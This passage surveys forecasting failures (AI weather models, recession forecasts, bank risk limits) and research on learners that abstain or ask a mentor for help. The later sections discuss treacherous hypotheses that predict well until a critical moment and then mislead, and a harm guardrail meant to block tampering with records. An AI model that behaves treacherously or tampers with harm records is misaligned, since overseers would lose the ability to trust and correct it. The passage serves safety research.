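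Part of the AI models' advantage depended on which dataset was used to score the forecasts. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the European Centre's estimate contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Scored against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble was better at predicting records three days ahead, but the AI models were better half a day later. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used readings from 5,778 weather stations. Against these readings, the AI models again scored better than the physics-based ensemble, by 7 to 10 per cent three days ahead and 16 to 19 per cent half a day later.

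Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on increasingly extreme thresholds. For heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18 to 34 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble at the old record, and 55 to 62 per cent better at two standard deviations above it. The standard deviation here measures how much the monthly maximum varies between years.

That improvement is little evidence of how well the AI models forecast such heat when it happens. Only 28 readings passed the higher threshold, and several may belong to the same heatwave. On those readings, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18 per cent worse than the physics-based ensemble's. Its overall score was better because it gave less probability to extreme heat that did not occur, while the physics-based ensemble predicted extreme heat about eight times as often as it happened. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but 28 readings,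 like the ten high-stakes rounds in the running example, provide little evidence about the cases that matter most.

The same ensemble predicted too few records in Wessel and colleagues' study, which used a finer grid, a different reference and no extra margin beyond the record. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that taking the thresholds from ERA5 may disadvantage the physics-based ensemble, because its simulated climate differs slightly from ERA5's.

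The evidence for the AI models is stronger for cold. Beyond the higher threshold, all four forecast the cold that occurred better than the physics-based ensemble did, and WeatherNext 2's error score was about half the ensemble's. The results for wind were mixed. At the old record, a small model called GenCast-mini scored 29 per cent worse than the physics-based ensemble two days ahead. At the higher threshold, WeatherNext 2 and another AI model were about 5 per cent worse ten days ahead.

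Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, evaluated forecasts of 178 tropical cyclones. For about 90 per cent of the 41 storms in the 2025 season with enough usable forecasts, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave the storm's actual position a higher probability density than the physics-based ensemble did. For GenCast, another AI model, the figure was 68 per cent for storms from 2021 to 2023. But both AI models forecast peak winds that were too weak at short and medium lead times, and the spread of their ensembles did not match their actual errors. The physics-based ensemble's average peak winds were within 10 per cent of the reference.

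The failure Sun and colleagues found was in forecasting intensity, and newer models still forecast cyclones that are too weak. This may partly come from their training data, since ERA5 understates the winds in cyclones. The newer models' better path forecasts do not show that the failure has gone away. The versions Sun and colleagues trained without strong cyclones also forecast paths well, because the large-scale winds that steer the storms are not rare.

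None of the October studies removed extreme events from the training data. A heat record in one town may resemble weather elsewhere in that data. The studies overturn the earlier finding on record heat, at least for 2022, but they do not show how the models would handle an event unlike anything in their training data. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out limits on forecasting such events.

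### Recessions

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examined growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Output fell in 153 of the 1,306 country-years, or about 12 per cent. The average private-sector forecast predicted only five of those 153 recessions by April of the year before each one. The last two columns below, calculated from the paper's counts, give the chance of a recession depending on what had been forecast.

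| When economists made the forecast | Recessions predicted, out of 153 | False alarms | Chance of recession if predicted | Chance if not predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 38% | 11.4% |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 44% | 10.9% |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 76% | 5.8% |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 78% | 3.0% |

A forecast of growth made in April of the year before therefore lowered the chance of a recession only from 11.7 to 11.4 per cent. A forecast of recession was much more informative, but there were only 13 of them.

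Five out of 153 is not enough to show that the forecasters did badly. A forecast of average growth falls below zero only when economists put the chance of a recession above roughly 50 per cent. If they had known only that recessions occur in 12 per cent of years, they would have been right to forecast growth every time, and would have missed every recession.

The way economists revised their forecasts is better evidence of a fault. If forecasters used all the news as soon as it arrived, nobody could predict their next revision from their previous ones. An and colleagues found that economists tended to follow one revision with another in the same direction. They revised faster in recession years, but not fast enough to avoid large errors. They also missed booms, and even in December of a boom year their forecasts were about 1.5 percentage points too low. Their forecasts were too close to normal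 in both recessions and booms, which suggests that optimism was not the main problem.

Consulting a second forecaster would hardly have helped. International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts from April of the year before missed 147 of the 153 recessions in An and colleagues' sample, and private-sector forecasts missed 148. By spring of the recession year, the IMF had predicted 81 of the 153. In a separate count reported by BNN Bloomberg (2019), the economist Andrew Brigden found that the IMF had predicted fewer than a quarter of the downturns since 1988 by the same point. His count includes very small economies such as Nauru, which may explain some of the difference.

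An and colleagues did not settle why economists miss recessions. Economists may lack the incentive to predict them, since a false prediction might damage a forecaster's reputation more than a correct one would help it. But economists also missed booms, which An and colleagues took as some evidence that forecasters lacked information instead. The results changed little when recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis were left out, so the difficulty of predicting such crises does not explain the failures.

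### Hospital alerts and bank risk limits

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Finlayson and colleagues reported in 2021 that the pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients and that the model was raising spurious alarms. Wong and colleagues, also writing in 2021, measured the change in alerts across 24 American hospitals. Daily alerts rose by 43 per cent while the number of patients fell by 35 per cent, and the share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent.

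Those figures show that staff could notice a change without waiting for outcomes, but not how many alerts were false, since hospitals had postponed routine operations and their remaining patients were sicker on average. If the model had instead started to miss sepsis cases, the number of alerts might have looked normal.

Bank risk models failed in 2007 and 2008 because markets changed faster than the models did. Banks commonly calculate a daily loss limit that they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100, or about 2.5 days a year. If the days are independent and the limit is right, the chance of exceeding it on ten or more days in a year is about one in 4,000. The Swiss bank UBS exceeded its limit on 29 days in 2007. That count is too high to be explained by people's tendency to remember conspicuous failures, because among several thousand bank-years, one or so might reach ten days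 by chance, but 29 would be practically impossible.

O'Brien and Szerszeń later found that losses at large American banks exceeded the limits less often than expected before the crisis, then too often and in clusters during it. Models that responded faster to recent volatility would have had fewer days over the limit, and those days would not have clustered. Even those models could have reacted to the first bad day only after it happened. Counting the days over the limit also treats a loss just over it the same as one that ruins the bank, so a model can pass this test even if the bank loses most of its money on the two or three days a year when the limit fails.

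## Declining to predict and asking for help

A monitor that waits for outcomes can detect a failure only after it has happened. A bank, for example, usually finds out that its risk model has failed in a crisis by losing money. A predictor can instead decline to predict whenever past data don't settle the answer. The user then needs something to fall back on, such as a human expert, a second instrument or a cautious default.

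The basic rule is to act only when all the hypotheses that are still plausible agree, and otherwise to ask for help. In the running example, one hypothesis is that the predictor stays reliable, and another is that it switches on round 10,001. These first disagree on round 10,001, so a system following the rule relies on the predictor until then and asks for help on that round, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

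If every hypothesis makes definite predictions and one of the hypotheses is true, a learner following this rule never makes a mistake, because it acts only on predictions that the true hypothesis also makes. Each correct answer from the expert eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner with 100 hypotheses asks at most 99 questions.

It is hard to decide which hypotheses are plausible enough to list. If the list includes a separate hypothesis for a switch on each of the next 20,000 rounds, one of them always gives a different prediction from the rest, and the rule requires asking for help in all 20,000. A shorter list means fewer requests for help, but the guarantee fails if the true hypothesis is not on it.

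### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, extend the rule to hypotheses that give probabilities. Their program learns to act as a human demonstrator would. Earlier theory assumed that the program could start again after a failure, like a self-driving program that gets a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues allow no restarts. In each round, the imitator does the following:

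1. It ranks its models of the demonstrator by their current weight.
2. It keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all the heavier ones.
3. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these models gives.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability, and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator to choose.

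Suppose an imitator keeps two models of a driver. One gives a 90 per cent chance of braking and a 10 per cent chance of accelerating, and the other gives 60 per cent and 40 per cent. The imitator then brakes with probability 60 per cent, accelerates with probability 10 per cent and asks for help with probability 30 per cent.

As long as the imitator keeps the true model, it never chooses an action on its own that the demonstrator would never take. The probability that it ever drops the true model is at most α divided by that model's prior weight.

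In a simulated test, the demonstrator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, who would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator started with 531,441 models and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. If the models had equal prior weights, the chance of the true one ever dropping out was at most about one in 190 million. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help 487 times per run on average, and no client left. About three-eighths of the steps required a recommendation, so it asked for help in roughly 4 per cent of those.

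The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on the sum, over all rounds, of the cube of the probability of asking. For the travel agency, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the imitator could ask at every step without exceeding it. They also acknowledge that α has to be well below the true model's prior weight, which is hard to estimate, and that a realistic list may not contain a perfect model of a person.

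### How many questions a switch can force

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which announced the imitator, Christiano described a case where any safe learner has to ask a great many questions. There are N hypotheses, one of them true, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. In every decision, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. This dissenter is wrong in all but one decision, where it is the true hypothesis and following the others would be catastrophic. The learner can't tell in advance which decision that is, so it has to ask every time.

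A learner that followed the majority would make only one mistake in this case, because that mistake would eliminate every false hypothesis. With 1,000 hypotheses, avoiding that mistake takes 1,000 questions. In general, the number of questions can grow in proportion to the inverse of the true hypothesis's prior weight, while the number of mistakes a majority vote can make grows only with the logarithm of that inverse.

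Cohen accepted the arithmetic but expected far fewer questions in practice. Treacherous hypotheses predict well until an important moment, then give a misleading prediction. Cohen argued that good moments for this are rare, so many of these hypotheses should mislead at the same moments, and a single question would then eliminate them together. Christiano doubted that the timing of capable treacherous hypotheses would coincide in this way.

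Kosoy proposed a rule under which the learner asks for help less often. It assumes that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ and that treacherous hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε. The learner can therefore discard any hypothesis with a prior weight below δ. For a yes-or-no question, it adds up the prior weights of the remaining hypotheses that support each answer. It gives the answer with more weight if the difference is greater than ε or if all the remaining hypotheses agree. Otherwise, it asks for help.

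A lead of more than ε cannot come from treacherous hypotheses alone, so the same answer must also lead among the honest ones. While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, the learner asks only when the two answers have nearly equal weight, and each question eliminates about half the weight. Later, each question eliminates at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more. The learner therefore asks roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions in total. If ε is 1 per cent and δ is one in 100,000, that is about 7 + 1,000, compared with up to 100,000 for the simple agreement rule.

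Christiano agreed that this solved the problem for hypotheses with definite predictions, and expected the number of questions to grow with the square of ε/δ when the person being predicted acts partly at random. But that ratio is large if treacherous hypotheses greatly outweigh the true one, and if it were 2¹⁰⁰, no expert could answer enough questions. Christiano added that efficient learning methods probably run one hypothesis most of the time, so running all the rivals as well could multiply the computation needed for each prediction by about ε/δ.

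### An upper bound on the chance of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses similar reasoning to build a guardrail, a check that blocks another system's action if it might be too dangerous. The paper compares the competing theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right about everything. A majority vote can miss a danger that only this member sees, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is a safe upper bound because it is always at least as high as the correct member's estimate.

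Some members deserve less attention than others, so the bound takes account of how well each theory fits the data. Let w be the true theory's prior weight and c the permitted chance that the bound ever fails. Then, with probability at least 1 − c, the following holds in every round:

true chance of harm ≤ the largest value, over all theories, of (current weight × predicted chance of harm) / (c × w).

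This follows from Ville's inequality, which implies that the true theory's weight has probability at most c of ever falling below c times its starting value. Unless it falls that low, the true theory's term in the formula is at least as large as the true chance of harm.

A small prior weight w on the true theory makes the bound useless. If c is 5 per cent and w is one in a million, dividing by c × w means multiplying by 20 million. If the true theory has gained almost all the weight and correctly puts the chance of harm at one in ten million, the bound on that chance is about 2, which rules out nothing because no probability can exceed 1. More data would not help, because w is set before any data is seen.

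A hypothesis that fits the record and then diverges from the truth is a problem even when w is large. Suppose a rival theory started with the same weight as the true one, has correctly predicted every outcome with certainty, and now predicts certain harm. Its weight cannot have fallen, so the bound is at least 1/c, or 20. A longer clean record would not lower the bound.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a tighter version, which keeps theories the same way the imitator does and takes the highest chance of harm that any of them predicts. This maximum cannot exceed 1, but α has to be below c × w, which is one in 20 million in the example. A theory with very little weight can therefore block an action.

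Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on an agent that chose repeatedly among ten actions with uncertain rewards, where too high a reward set off an explosion. With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a simple guardrail that used a weighted average of the theories. They list limiting the guardrail's overcaution as an open problem.

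The theories "harm has occurred" and "the system has recorded harm" fit the data equally well until the first time the records are wrong, so earlier data can't show which is right. The advantage of keeping both is that a guardrail can still block the first attempt to tamper with the records, provided tampering counts as harmful under the theory about real harm.

### Relying on a mentor's past answers

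The methods described so far need a prior over hypotheses, which is often impractical to calculate with. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) relies instead on similarity between situations. In each round, the learner sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates the right kind of action for that input. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe.

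The learner's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its payoffs in each round, so small risks accumulate. A learner with a payoff of 0.9999 in each of 10,000 rounds loses only 0.0001 per round on average, but has a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe. An ordinary regret bound is therefore not enough, because it only guarantees that the average loss shrinks. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's, and want it to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. They also want the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to approach zero.

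In general, if the number of questions to the mentor grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches certainty, even if the mentor would always avoid it. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues use random points on a line as inputs and divide the line into sections. Each section has its own safe action, and knowing the safe action for one section gives no information about the others.

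Suppose there are a million rounds, 1,000 questions and 30,000 sections. At least 29,000 of the sections get no question, and in those the learner can only guess. Under the paper's formula, a wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of only one in 120,000. But the learner guesses wrong in about half of the rounds, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 2 per cent.

The positive result needs further assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of rules that a learner could master if mistakes were harmless. A standard measure of such a class is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. For example, the class "operate if the spot is larger than a certain size" has one rule for each size and a VC dimension of 1. A low VC dimension is enough only if nobody can control the inputs too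 precisely. An opponent with complete control could keep choosing a spot in the middle of the range where the cutoff might still lie, and make the learner wrong every time. Plaut and colleagues therefore either limit how concentrated the inputs can be or require a class for which even such an opponent can force only a limited number of mistakes.

They also assume local generalization, meaning that an action the mentor chose for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. The possible loss is at most L times the distance between the inputs, for some constant L. The learner does not need to know L, but it must be able to measure how far a new input is from earlier ones. Without an assumption like this, a single departure from the mentor's policy could be fatal, and no learner could avoid every departure.

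The learner runs a version of Hedge on the possible policies and asks the mentor at random times to update the policies' weights. It also asks whenever it is considering an action that the mentor has never chosen for a sufficiently similar input. Hedge keeps the number of mistakes low, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits the harm from each remaining mistake. Together they make both the regret and the share of rounds with questions approach zero. The learner never has to observe a payoff. This is realistic because people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

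A learner can avoid catastrophe and still achieve very little. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to learners that also seek reward in a world where some actions have permanent effects. A learner cannot solve this problem without help. If one untried action leads to permanently high reward and another to permanently low reward, the learner has no way to tell which is which, however cautious it is.

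Some earlier work judged such a learner only by how well it did in the situations it reached. A learner that had ruined its prospects could get a perfect score, because nothing it did afterwards mattered. The 2025 paper instead runs the learner and the mentor separately from the same starting point and compares their total rewards. Through a ruinous action, the learner can lose at most the reward from all T rounds, so its total falls short of the mentor's by at most about T times the regret for catastrophe. Since that regret approaches zero, the average shortfall per round does too.

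The share of rounds in which the learner asks for help can fall extremely slowly. If n numbers describe each input, it falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constant factors, a learner with one number per input asks in about 3 per cent of a million rounds, and a learner with ten numbers asks in about 53 per cent. With ten numbers, getting down to 1 per cent would take about 10⁴⁴ rounds. Plaut and colleagues attribute this partly to the learner starting with no data, and suggest that an initial dataset could help a lot. They also acknowledge that their method needs a perfect way of recognising unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has.

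Recognising unfamiliar inputs would help only in a critical round that looks different from the record, such as a flood far above any earlier water level. GARBO's message about Normandy, by contrast, resembled his earlier reports in most ways that a measure of distance would detect. The mentor's policy is also fixed in this theory, so if the world changes in a way that makes old advice dangerous without changing the inputs, the learner will keep following it.

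### Abstaining when an adversary inserts inputs

In another line of work, the learner may abstain but has no mentor, and an adversary can insert any number of inputs among the ordinary ones, which all come from one probability distribution. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies this setting for yes-or-no questions whose correct answers always follow one fixed rule from a known class with VC dimension d. Every wrong answer counts as a mistake, but an abstention counts against the learner only if the input was ordinary. The learner never finds out which inputs the adversary inserted.

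If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, a setting β > 0 controls the trade-off. Over T rounds, the number of mistakes is at most

d × log(1+β) / log(4/3),

and the expected number of needless abstentions is at most 2T/β. With d = 10 and both T and β equal to one million, that gives at most about 480 mistakes and two needless abstentions. Each hundredfold reduction in abstentions adds about 160 to the limit on mistakes.

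The learner scores how much uncertainty about the rule remains, based on how many random ordinary inputs the surviving rules could still label in every possible way. For each new input, it works out what the score would be if the answer were yes and if it were no. It abstains if both scores would be more than three-quarters of the current one. Otherwise, it gives the answer that would leave the higher score. If that answer is wrong, the score falls by at least a quarter. The score starts at no more than (1+β)^d and cannot fall below 1, so the number of mistakes is limited. Abstentions are rare on ordinary inputs because few of them would keep both scores above the three-quarters threshold.

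If the learner does not know the distribution, the trade-off is much worse. For any 0 ≤ α < 1, Blanchard and colleagues achieve T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) needless abstentions, up to constant factors. With d = 10, a million rounds and α = 1/2, that is on the order of 1,000 mistakes and 10,000 abstentions. This result assumes that the adversary chooses the inserted inputs in advance. Earlier in the year, *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) had given the first such guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension. However, when the two kinds of error were balanced, both grew roughly as T^(3/4), which is about 32,000 for a million rounds.

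Setting α to 0 keeps the number of mistakes constant but makes the number of needless abstentions grow in proportion to T. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this on the hardest problems. With d = 10, their formula implies that a learner whose expected number of mistakes is below one must abstain needlessly in at least about 1 per cent of rounds, however long it runs.

*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) explains why not knowing the distribution matters so much. A simplified version of the argument has 10,000 rounds in 100 blocks of 100. Each block draws its inputs at random from its own set of 100 options, all new to the learner, and the right answer is yes for exactly one option in the set. One block contains the ordinary inputs and the adversary inserted the rest, but the learner cannot tell which block is the ordinary one.

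A learner that predicts no for every new option will be wrong in about 63 blocks. One that abstains on new options until the yes appears avoids those mistakes, but will abstain needlessly about 44 times in the ordinary block. If the learner could identify the ordinary inputs, it could abstain in the other 99 blocks without penalty.

Like the mistake bound for Bayesian mixtures, these bounds do not limit which rounds the mistakes fall on, so all 480 could fall on critical rounds. This is a real risk when an adversary chooses some of the inputs, because the adversary may know which errors would do the most damage. The results also allow for strange inputs but assume that the relation between inputs and correct answers never changes.

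### The costs of asking and waiting

A predictor that learns from a mentor is at best about as safe as the mentor. If the mentor has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a learner with zero regret has the same chance. Plaut and colleagues therefore think that high-stakes uses require a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that people should perhaps avoid a use if no such mentor exists. The mentor also needs a separate source of information, because a hydrologist who checks a doubtful flood forecast against the same broken gauge adds nothing.

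Waiting for an answer may be worse than relying on a risky prediction. Suppose the critical round in the running example has stakes of 1,000. After ten high-stakes rounds without a failure, Laplace's rule gives a one in 12 chance of failure, so relying on the predictor has an expected loss of about 83. Asking a mentor who is wrong 2 per cent of the time has an expected loss of 20, so it is worthwhile if the loss from the delay is less than about 63. If the loss is greater, the user should rely on the predictor, even though plausible hypotheses imply different behaviour.

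Yu and Blanchard argue that abstaining is often much less harmful than an error in high-risk uses, because it can trigger a conservative default or a human review. If a program gives no result for a scan, a doctor can usually examine it. But sometimes no default is safe. If a flood service declines to forecast while the river is rising, the town has to decide without a forecast whether to evacuate, and staying put until an expert responds may be the most dangerous choice.

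An adversary can even exploit the delay. If a German commander had distrusted GARBO's message about Normandy but kept the divisions in the Pas de Calais until someone could check it, he would still have done what the Allies wanted.

Kosoy's analysis assumes that asking for help instead of predicting can never make safe behaviour unsafe, an assumption Kosoy said should be questioned. Christiano worried that many systems might stop to ask at the same moment. If a thousand systems share the same hypotheses, the same unusual event will make them all ask, and experts who can easily answer a few questions a day may not be able to answer a thousand at once.
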